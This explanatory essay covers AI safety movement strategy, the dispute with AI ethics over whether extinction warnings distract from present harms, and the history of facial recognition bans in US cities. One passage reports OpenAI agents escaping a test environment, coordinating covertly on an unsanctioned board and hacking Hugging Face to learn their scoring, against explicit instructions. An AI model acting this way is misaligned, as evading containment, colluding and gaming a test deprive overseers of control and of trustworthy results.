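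The essay doesn't tell AI safety advocates to stay out of politics, which would be impossible for people who want governments to regulate some of the world's richest companies. It distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, such as licensing, treaties and control of computing power, from "hobby politics", such as opinions on the Middle East, immigration, feminism or housing in San Francisco. Each hobby opinion uses up credibility that the whole movement shares. The essay therefore proposes three rules:

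- Organizations should be formally nonpartisan, with no endorsements except perhaps on AI safety itself.
- The more public a person's role, the more that person should keep quiet about other causes.
- The movement should deliberately cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

The essay's two lists omit jobs, child safety, surveillance and data centers, although real alliances are mostly about these subjects. One commenter noted that many people in AI safety, like McCoy, trace such problems to a single root cause. Another expected AI to kill everyone by first producing extreme inequalities of power, in other words a dictatorship that later turns into something worse. For that person, opposing concentrated power is as essential as a treaty. Two advocates could follow the essay's rule and reach opposite conclusions about joining a union's campaign, because they disagree about where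 the danger comes from.

Critics use the word "omnicause" for two different faults. Some mean that a movement has too many subjects and will lose the main one. According to Transformer, Leicht fears that existential risk would drop out of whatever legislation passes. Others mean that all the subjects come from one side of politics. A Transformer reader who wanted to recruit the populist right complained of AI risk becoming part of a "broader lefty-activist omnicause". The first fault calls for dropping subjects, but a movement that leans too far left might do better to add one. This reader suggested telling conservatives that AI could leave them on permanent handouts, with no way to better themselves through work.

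The asteroid is an imperfect comparison to AI because nobody is building it for profit, and deflecting it wouldn't affect who has a job or holds power. The astronomer is also only sharing her opinions. If she had been seeking money for a deflection mission, joining forces with zoning reformers might have helped her get it, even though it would have looked odd.

The sharpest criticism in the comments on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* is that avoiding one political side can push people toward another. The critic argued that AI safety people were "allergic to the left" and so lacked its suspicion of commercial motives. Many became "enablers" by working for AI companies, which went on to race each other. A reply objected that most people at those companies are fairly apolitical and just like working on interesting technology. It added that much of the left considers AI a scam, which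 makes it a strange ally for people who expect AI to transform the world. This disagreement can't be settled, but the critic is surely right that a movement that avoids political allies still has friends, and many of AI safety's friends worked in the industry it wanted to restrain.

### Lessons from climate change

The essay's main historical evidence is the climate movement. Opinion polarized even though the movement's message was universal. The essay blames industry first. Companies that stood to lose from carbon taxes and drilling limits spent decades and billions of dollars making climate change look like a left-wing cause. The proposed remedies, such as regulation and international cooperation, also resembled things the left already wanted. Activists then took up the other causes of the day, and skeptical Republicans concluded that climate policy was part of a package they disliked.

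On this account, industry lobbying was a major cause, and it might have had the same effect however carefully activists had behaved. The essay argues that hostile opponents make discipline more necessary, because they can use activists' careless statements against them. That is plausible, but it's hard to tell the two causes apart from the history, since the lobbying and the loose talk happened together. Survey experiments that attach social programs to climate policies are a better test. Staying silent about housing also wouldn't change the remedies, and the essay notes that "regulate tech companies" already sounds left-wing.

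A commenter found this account too simple, noting that almost half of prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, favor action on climate change. The commenter suspected that AI safety would instead divide nationalists from internationalists. The disagreement between Sanders and Bannon over whether to negotiate with China or cut it off fits that prediction fairly well.

People with experience of the climate movement draw different lessons from it. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that in an alliance with broader anti-AI groups, AI safety would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" who misunderstood the situation. Felix de Simone of PauseAI's American branch, who once worked in environmental policy, also wants to avoid polarization, but he warns against trusting industry. Transformer notes that linking long-term warming to immediate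 harms such as traffic fumes helped people understand it, and McCoy and Sherman want to do something similar with AI.

A commenter on Barnett's post argued that climate measures become very unpopular when they raise the price of petrol, meat and holiday flights, and that people who enjoy using chatbots might be just as upset to lose them. Neither reaction has much to do with how many causes the activists took up.

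### Leaving the agenda to others

McCoy's warning that Congress will legislate with or without AI safety groups is also a reply to Leicht. In a 2025 Seismic poll that Transformer cites, existential risk came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Legislators who follow such polls may never address it in a bill.

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026) supports McCoy's argument with the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. The bill would have applied only to very large or expensive models, and would have required safety protocols, yearly outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. Insiders recommend moderate requests of this kind, but the leading AI companies fought the bill and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The essay concludes that the companies will not let any worthwhile rule pass until public pressure changes what is politically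 possible. One veto can't prove that, but it is some evidence against the hope that moderate requests will meet little resistance.

Joining a coalition doesn't guarantee that AI safety concerns will get attention. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt the construction of data centers. Sanders spoke at length about existential risk, but Transformer's Shakeel Hashim noticed that Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. Hashim called AI safety "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition and wondered whether its concerns would survive once Ocasio-Cortez took over from Sanders as leader of the populist left. He still thought populism might be the only way for existential risk to get any attention.

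Junior partners may also feel pressure to keep quiet when their allies are wrong. Andy Masley, a writer who is very worried about advanced AI, has spent a lot of time correcting false claims about the environmental impact of data centers. People often ask him why he doesn't go along with the claims for the sake of AI safety. Understanding AI agrees with the safety advocates who say that campaigners greatly exaggerate data centers' water use. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* disagrees, at least on tactics, and argues that such corrections do AI safety more harm than good because they make the public feel stupid. It recommends first acknowledging the larger complaint, that companies care nothing for the towns where they build, and then correcting the details. Advocates can do that honestly, but if they repeated a figure they knew to be false, they would lose the expert credibility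 that Leicht considers one of the field's two main assets.

The essay's example is the Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, whose members include an effective altruism group at Carnegie Mellon University, the Pitt Democrats and two unions with about 1,000 members each. Including the Pitt Democrats fits poorly with the rule of nonpartisanship, and the essay mentions no Republican counterpart. But the coalition's stated purpose is AI safety, specifically a treaty between two countries, so the unions have joined its campaign instead of asking AI safety advocates to join one of theirs.

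## The case that extinction warnings distract from present harms

Alex McCoy and Anton Leicht both start from AI safety and ask which groups it should ally with. But many people in AI ethics say they were already campaigning on bias, surveillance and work when AI safety arrived and took the attention, the money and even the word "safety".

The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell warned about the biases and costs of large language models. The four replied within days that the letter focused on the wrong dangers. They saw the danger in companies that exploit workers,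 take people's data, flood the public with synthetic media and concentrate power, and wanted rules requiring those companies to disclose their training data and label synthetic media. Gebru had already researched present harms as a co-author of Gender Shades, a 2018 study of racial and gender bias in commercial face analysis.

Bender's view had not softened by May 2026. In the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) discussed a panel that Bernie Sanders had hosted on the existential threat of AI and treated it as the latest step in the senator's "descent into doomerism".

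AI safety is newer to front pages and legislatures than to research. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal beginnings of both AI safety and AI ethics to the mid-2010s, though AI ethics grew out of a longer tradition of studying how algorithms affect society.

People who call extinction warnings a distraction may mean that attention is scarce, that the warnings are industry marketing, or that the philosophy behind AI safety is objectionable. Each claim needs its own evidence. The last two are also in tension, because if AI safety researchers sincerely hold a strange philosophy, they are not inventing a danger to sell software.

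### Does one worry crowd out another?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe what they call the Distraction Argument. The argument is that talent, funding and attention are finite, so focusing on unlikely but enormous disasters diverts them from harms that marginalized people already suffer, and delays justice for those people until a speculative future has been dealt with. The editors of *Nature* took a similar position in 2023, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply).

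Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, balancing each sample for ideology and gender.

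Participants in the main treatment groups read five headlines with their opening lines. Each group read about one topic: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

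If extinction stories crowd out other worries, people who read them should rate immediate harms lower. The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few would look significant by chance, so they adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
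|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
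| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only one of the seven results for immediate harms is negative, but it is the largest of the seven and narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance, so it shouldn't be dismissed. The third experiment did not reproduce it, but it was not an exact repeat, because participants rated every statement instead of one from each category. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, and the data don't support a much stronger conclusion. They also found that people in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

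Participants can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten without choosing between them, but a committee chair with one free afternoon can hold only one hearing, and a foundation can spend a grant only once. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individual minds. It considers the effect on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. Settling that would take a study comparing grant budgets or hearing schedules before and after a wave of extinction news. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

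Replications are hard to find. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard on March 11, 2026, but the surveys covered existential risk, not present harms. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions in 2024, well before the alarming news of September 2026.

That month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that almost everyone at the leading laboratories saw a decent chance of AI killing everybody by the end of the decade. Brian Merchant, who had earlier reported that such talk put off part of the labor left, doesn't believe AI will exterminate anyone. But in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026), he wrote that the idea might "help fuel the movement" against big technology companies. If so, attention to extinction would bring more attention to labor's complaints.

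Twelve days later, Merchant was more pessimistic. *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as "poised for maximal profit" from a story in which somebody must manage a rogue superintelligence. On the Tech Won't Save Us podcast episode *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI* (2026), the researcher and artist Eryk Salvaggio argued that the story of an all-powerful AI, together with the regulations that companies propose in response, makes it harder to push for solutions to the harms of generative AI. On this view, people can stay as worried about bias as ever while legislators consider remedies designed for a different problem. The survey experiments do not contradict this version of the distraction argument, which is the one that matters most to a coalition.

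### The warnings as a sales pitch

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that extinction warnings appeal to investors because a machine that could destroy humanity must be very powerful. In his view, insiders who give these warnings are really announcing that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Merchant calls this "doom marketing" and thinks it is aimed at investors, business partners and governments as well as customers. Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* and describes extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed.

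Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about catastrophic AI in the early 2000s, before there was a chatbot industry with products to advertise. Still, fear of AI has brought in money. Merchant notes that Elon Musk gave the danger of AI as his reason for funding OpenAI at its start. Musk may have been sincere, but warnings about AI would still have helped fund its development.

Some of the loudest warnings about AI have come from people leaving the companies that build it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely and put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent (Fortune 2026). Ilya Sutskever resigned as OpenAI's chief scientist in 2024 amid disputes over how much priority to give safety. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". People who resign can have motives of their own, including book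 deals and new ventures, but Coxon told the public that the leading companies were not acting responsibly, which their marketing departments would not have wanted.

The warnings have worked poorly as advertising to ordinary people. In an NBC survey that Understanding AI cited in spring 2026, 26 percent of Americans had a positive impression of AI and 46 percent had a negative one. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the problem AI companies face. Their staff work daily with rapidly improving systems that amaze and sometimes frighten them, while most Americans know AI as an occasionally delightful convenience. If a company tells those Americans that future systems will be vastly more powerful, they ask why the company is racing to build them.

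Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has tried to find a tone between the two. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he asks people to discuss the risks while avoiding "doomerism", by which he means both thinking that doom is inevitable and treating AI risk in a quasi-religious way. A critic could call this better marketing, since it presents the company as the sober builder of something dangerous. But if this tone also counts as marketing, it is hard to think of anything an executive could say that would count against the theory that the warnings are marketing.

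Companies' actions are more informative, though they can be read as evidence for or against the sincerity of the warnings. In *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say*, Merchant (2026) asked the writers Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor why people would keep building something that they thought might kill everyone. Company leaders may not believe the warnings, or they may believe them but continue because each expects a less careful rival to build it first. AI executives have also paid for campaigns against supporters of safety laws. This would be odd if the warnings were advertising, unless the executives wanted their technology to seem powerful without being regulated.

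The warnings could be both good for business and true, so some skeptics argue about the technology itself. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven and limited. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligence.

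Events in 2026 made it harder to dismiss the idea that AI systems could escape human control. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Merchant blames people for such incidents, arguing that AI does these things because somebody programmed and directed it to. But the agents had been explicitly told not to access the web, as Leigh Phillips pointed out in a reply to the left's skeptics, Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026). Merchant is right about whom to hold accountable, because OpenAI is responsible for what it built and how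 poorly it contained it, but wrong about how the incident happened. The mistake matters because a company that could direct its agents reliably would not have had this problem.

A swarm of agents cheating on a test is far from extinction, but it is a real case of the failure that AI safety researchers had described in advance. That makes their warnings harder to dismiss as a sales pitch.

Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, reached a similar position within two days, moving from suspicion of the people issuing the warnings to wanting accountable ones. On October 6, in the site's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, he found it bizarre that an industry should call its product essential, inevitable and quite possibly lethal to everyone within two or three years. He also noticed that rationalists, effective altruists (who try to work out how to do the most good) and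 longtermists (who give great weight to the far future) were everywhere among both the builders and the people sounding the alarm. A friend then objected that strange beliefs don't make the risk unreal. In the site's follow-up, *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, Marshall agreed and asked who the reliable narrators were, if not these people. He also spoke well of a proposal from the think tank RAND, which many AI safety advocates would support, to establish that new systems are safe before anyone builds or releases them and to give public institutions a say in the decision.

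Suspicion runs deeper in the labor movement, where many people see AI as the latest form of automation and surveillance, Merchant told Understanding AI. Union negotiators have a practical reason to dislike talk of superintelligence, because it leads employers who believe it to think workers will soon be replaceable. Still, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, in 2024. Phillips wants labor power and state regulation to work together against AI's dangers, and asks the left not to dismiss whistleblowers as "tech bros".

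### The utopia behind the field

Émile Torres objects to the original purpose of AI safety. Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019 and now calls its outlook TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), part of a series on the extinction debate, Torres reconstructs the field's origins as an argument.

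The movement's founders hoped that humans would become a new posthuman species, spread through space and run planet-sized computers, with trillions of people living in simulations. This required technologies, such as superintelligence, that might also kill everyone. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed not developing them. Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky found this unacceptable because it gave up the utopia. When Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, it covered anything that would prevent such a future, so never building superintelligence would itself be a catastrophe. Torres concludes that an "aligned" superintelligence is one that delivers the utopia.

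Torres calls this aim "pro-extinctionist", though *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) explains that most of these thinkers want to become the posthumans themselves, by merging their minds with machines or uploading them to computers. Posthumans would still replace our biological species. Torres limits the charge to AI safety "as traditionally conceived".

Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that there is nothing sinister about people working together for a better world, as atheists have done at least since the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. It also objects that Torres's case for calling the movement dangerous depends heavily on its members' fondness for wild thought experiments. In one, Bostrom weighs a tiny reduction in extinction risk against the certain deaths of many living people.

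Torres's history helps predict where allies will disagree. A temporary pause suits both people who want a safe superintelligence later and people who never want one, but a permanent ban suits only the second group. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI research until the United States had a safety regime, as Phillips reported. If Torres is right about the traditional goal, people who still hold it are likely to object to the ban.

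But we can learn little from the philosophy about whether a particular AI system is safe, and few people need it to fear AI. Will Fithian, a professor at Berkeley, for example, came to the Stop the AI Race march in March 2026 straight from his son's sixth birthday party. Understanding AI describes him tearing up over whether the boy would survive.

### Two research fields that seldom meet

To measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics research, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI's effects. They used lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and then a language model, to pick out 6,442 relevant papers. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 matched both. AI safety had therefore not displaced AI ethics at these conferences,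 although the counts don't show which field got larger grants.

Roytburg and Miller then mapped who had written papers together. In their network, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed inside one field. Links between the fields depended on very few people and publications. Only 5 percent of papers provided more than 85 percent of those links. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations inside one field rose to 90.7 percent.

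The separation may be less stark than it looks. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51 percent had matched keywords from both lists. The study also left out preprints, where AI safety researchers publish much of their work.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 on AI safety. The sample included preprints, and the safety papers came partly from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The scores put 95.4 percent of papers in a category labelled "disengagement". Another 72 papers acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to build on both, and 32 attacked the other side. Attacks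 were more common in ethics papers, while safety papers were more likely to acknowledge the other field or try to build on both.

"Disengagement" is a loaded word for most of this research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but leaving superintelligence out of a paper on bias in mortgage lending isn't a refusal. A safer reading is that the open hostility so visible on podcasts is rare in the research itself.

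AI ethics and AI safety share problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the two fields overlap heavily on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Roytburg and Miller pair ethics researchers' demand that a system explain its decisions with safety researchers' attempts to understand its inner workings, because both respond to the fact that nobody can see why a model does what it does. They also pair ethics researchers' concern with accountability for harm with safety researchers' search for ways to supervise systems too complex for one person to check.

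Researchers also disagree about methods. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Most agreed that studying real people was valuable, but the technical researchers tended to value it less and to collaborate less across disciplines. The team recruited mainly through a conference that brings both communities together, so the sample probably includes few people with no interest in the other community.

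Roytburg and Miller propose shared research programs and venues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest workshops built around structured disagreement, joint attempts to make a system fail, and tests, standards or policy proposals that both fields design. They would start with shared problems and leave open whether the communities or their worldviews can or should unite. For example, ethics researchers might examine a hiring system for discrimination while safety researchers examine the same system for signs that it behaves differently when it is being tested. Both groups would need the same access from the company.

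Political allies usually settle for coexistence, in which each side states its priorities and avoids the hard questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that this lets divergent groups form broad coalitions and present a united front to regulators. They also warn that both fields can neglect the problems they share, and that either side can mention the other's concerns for appearance's sake without changing what it asks for.

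## Facial recognition and policing: do restrictions outlast the anger that passed them?

AI ethics researchers helped win some of the first laws against a particular use of AI. In 2019, American cities began to ban police from using facial recognition, software that identifies people by comparing images of their faces. Campaigners had combined a technical complaint about the software's errors with a much older fight over policing. Several years have passed since the largest protests, long enough to see which bans have lasted.

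### Errors in three commercial products

The best-known evidence of errors came from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing collections of test photographs showed mostly light-skinned people, about 80 percent in one and 86 percent in another, so a product could score well overall while often failing on everyone else. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the rest as "darker".

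Each product had to label every face as male or female. The table gives the percentage it got wrong.

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

An error rate of a third is very poor, since tossing a coin would be wrong only half the time. The overall scores, between 88 and 94 percent correct, did not show this. Worse photographs from the African parliaments might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa's parliament, which had sharp, consistent portraits and the widest range of skin types. There Microsoft's product mislabeled 23.8 percent of darker women and no one in the other groups.

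Police use facial recognition for a different task, comparing a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known people. *Gender Shades* did not measure how often that produces the wrong name. But Buolamwini and Gebru themselves connected their work to policing. They cited research showing that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped by police and to be subjected to facial recognition searches, and warned that a mistaken but high-confidence match could lead to a false accusation. This frame bridging gave people who already distrusted the police a reason to care about software accuracy.

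The companies improved their products quickly. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5 percent for Microsoft, 4 percent for Face++ and 17 percent for IBM. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* in January 2019, before any American city had banned the technology.

### San Francisco's coalition

On May 14, 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The law also required departments to get approval before acquiring any surveillance technology. *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traced the law to the case of Denise Green. An automated license-plate reader had mistaken her Lexus for a stolen car, and six officers forced her to her knees at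 gunpoint. The city paid $500,000 to settle the lawsuits, and officials then began to look at surveillance more widely.

ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* names 27 groups that supported the law, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) itself. The others include the racial-justice group Color of Change, the Coalition on Homelessness, the Transgender Law Center and the local Democratic Socialists of America. The list also includes the Tenth Amendment Center, which wants to limit federal power, but no AI safety group.

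The groups warned in a joint statement that face surveillance would "supercharge discriminatory policing, stifle civic engagement, and entangle people with ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement). People might avoid protests if police could identify everyone in the crowd, and immigrants might stay away from public places if they thought the city's cameras could help federal agents find them.

San Francisco's ban met little organized opposition. Stop Crime SF, a neighborhood group with more than 500 members, agreed that the software was too inaccurate to use but wanted a moratorium instead of a ban. Its vice president, Joel Engardio, argued in a *Statement on San Francisco’s Ban of Facial Recognition Technology* that better software could help find missing children and people with dementia. He also wanted an exemption for big events such as the Pride parade, fearing that terrorists would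 target a city known not to use the technology. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wanted minimum performance standards rather than a ban and regarded overpolicing as a separate problem.

Some of the technology's critics also preferred a moratorium, for other reasons. Clare Garvie, a researcher at Georgetown University, told VentureBeat that police should stop using facial recognition until communities had had their say and strict rules were in place. The policy analyst Mutale Nkonde thought a pause would give researchers time to collect evidence for a permanent ban. But the law's author, Supervisor Aaron Peskin, considered the technology dangerous even if it worked equally well on all races. Brian Hofer, an attorney who helped draft the law, expected the technology to become more accurate and said, "that's my greater concern, that it will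 be perfect surveillance".

Engardio's moratorium would have ended once the software worked. Hofer's objection would have become stronger.

### The protests of 2020

Seven cities, all in California and Massachusetts, had banned police use of facial recognition by the end of 2019, according to Vice, so the protests of the following summer did not prompt the first bans. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family because software had wrongly matched him to a shoplifter on video. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had backed the San Francisco law, wrote that with his arrest the research "left the realm of the theoretical".

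On May 25, 2020, a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. The next month, Boston's council voted unanimously to ban facial recognition. Portland, Oregon, went further in September by also restricting its use by private businesses, and in October Vermont became the first state to ban police use. New Orleans passed its ban in December, after activists learned that the police had been using the technology while denying it.

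In Minneapolis, campaigners had been working on a general law about police surveillance. After Floyd's death they narrowed it to facial recognition, and the council unanimously passed a ban in February 2021. Munira Mohammed of the ACLU of Minnesota told Vice that before the summer of 2020 it would have been harder to persuade the city's average middle-aged white resident. Virginia followed in April 2021. The bill's sponsor, Delegate Lashrecse Aird, had originally proposed only to require local governments' approval for police use, but found enough support in the state senate for an outright ban.

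Three large technology companies also responded within weeks of Floyd's death. IBM told Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition face-matching software for a year, and in 2021 extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress passed a law governing it, which Congress has not done.

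These pledges covered less than the publicity suggested. Police could still buy from specialists such as Idemia and Clearview AI, which matches faces against pictures collected from social media. In 2023 Liberty Investigates and The Verge reported that IBM had agreed to build a biometrics system, including face matching, for Britain's Home Office in a deal worth nearly £55 million. IBM, which had written its own pledge and could decide what it covered, denied that the system was the kind of general-purpose product it had given up.

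### Virginia and New Orleans change their minds

Virginia's ban took effect in July 2021 and lasted about a year. Legislators voted to relax it after eight months, as Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reported, and the new law took effect in July 2022. Industry lobbyists had little say in the original ban, but they were prepared this time. Aird told Reuters, in a report carried by Carrier Management (2022), that the companies wanted a model for defeating bans across the country.

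The Security Industry Association, the industry's lobby group, noted in *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) that a majority of each party supported the reversal, including every state senator in the Legislative Black Caucus. The ACLU of Virginia said that the reversal's critics also came from across the political spectrum.

The new law responded to the complaint about racial errors by allowing police to use the technology only if it met accuracy standards. The Code of Virginia requires software to reach "98 percent true positives" in a relevant test by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with little variation by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. The law also banned live surveillance and did not allow a match alone to justify a warrant. Someone who had opposed facial recognition only because of *Gender Shades* could reasonably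 have accepted these terms.

Lifting the ban did not have much visible effect on policing. No police department in Virginia reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025). In a survey, only three of 154 departments said they had used it. Departments that had never looked into it mostly cited a lack of money or staff, or said the idea hadn't come up. Very few mentioned the difficulty of complying with the rules. The figures rely on departments' own reports, and some Virginia officers had previously used the technology without their superiors' knowledge, but they suggest that campaigners and lobbyists cared more about the ban than most police chiefs did.

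Crime mattered more in New Orleans, where police asked the council to repeal its ban on facial recognition after two years in which homicide reports were 67 percent higher than in the previous two. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2022) joined a coalition urging the council to keep the ban, arguing that the technology had no demonstrated effect on crime. On July 21, 2022, the council voted 4 to 2 to let police request facial recognition searches when investigating violent crimes. Mayor LaToya Cantrell called it "a win for everybody" in the City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022).

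The police then went beyond the relaxed rules. Project NOLA, a nonprofit led by a former officer, collects video from more than 5,000 cameras on private property and added live facial recognition in 2022, according to Michigan Public (2025). It sent officers alerts when a camera spotted someone on a watch list. EPIC's *Project Dystopia* calls this a clear violation of the 2022 law, which allowed searches only for specific cases. After the Washington Post exposed the arrangement in May 2025, the council considered legalizing it. The proposal would have made New Orleans the first US city with a formal live facial surveillance program, Bolts reported. Its sponsor withdrew it that August, and his spokesperson said it needed more study, including of a new state law on immigration enforcement, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

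A 2019 California law barred police from using facial recognition on body cameras, but state senators had added an expiry date before it passed. Supporters of the technology therefore only had to prevent an extension, and the ban lapsed at the beginning of 2023.

San Francisco's coalition was better able to defend its law. In early 2022 Mayor London Breed proposed a ballot measure that would have created large exceptions to the surveillance ordinance. Nearly three dozen groups opposed it, and Breed withdrew it after two months. ACLU of Northern California's *The Fight Against Surveillance in San Francisco* attributes the withdrawal to the network built in 2019. A few months later the network failed to stop the supervisors from giving police live access to private cameras, but it won a 15-month limit and an independent audit. In 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which let police start using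 new surveillance technology before the supervisors had approved a policy for it.

Organization alone doesn't explain why San Francisco's ban survived, since New Orleans also had committed local activists and national allies. Nor does the timing of the protests, because Boston and Minneapolis passed bans after Floyd's death and kept them. Mohammed's explanation fits Virginia better. She told Vice that campaigners so often work in cities because police lobbyists are particularly powerful in state legislatures.

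### What accuracy changed

The coalition had been arguing both that the software makes mistakes, especially about Black people, and that it gives the police too much power. In 2019, supporters of a ban didn't have to choose between these arguments.

NIST's tests weakened the first argument. In 2018 the agency reported that the best software failed to find the right person in a large database in only 0.2 percent of searches, down from 4 percent in 2014. Its 2019 study of 189 algorithms found that many, when comparing two photographs, wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm. But some of the most accurate search software showed no detectable racial difference in false matches. A legislator could now respond to *Gender Shades* by requiring police to buy the better products.

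That reply had a weakness, because Virginia's 98 percent rule counts true positives, or how often the software finds someone who really is in the database. Robert Williams was the victim of a false positive, in which the software suggests the wrong person. A system can meet the 98 percent rule and still produce many false positives, although Virginia's separate rule about racial variation might catch some of these cases.

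False positives also become more common as databases grow. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers once in every 10 million comparisons. Searching a database of 10 million faces would produce one wrong match on average, and searching 250 million would produce 25. The operator can require a closer resemblance, but then the system will miss more of the people it should find.

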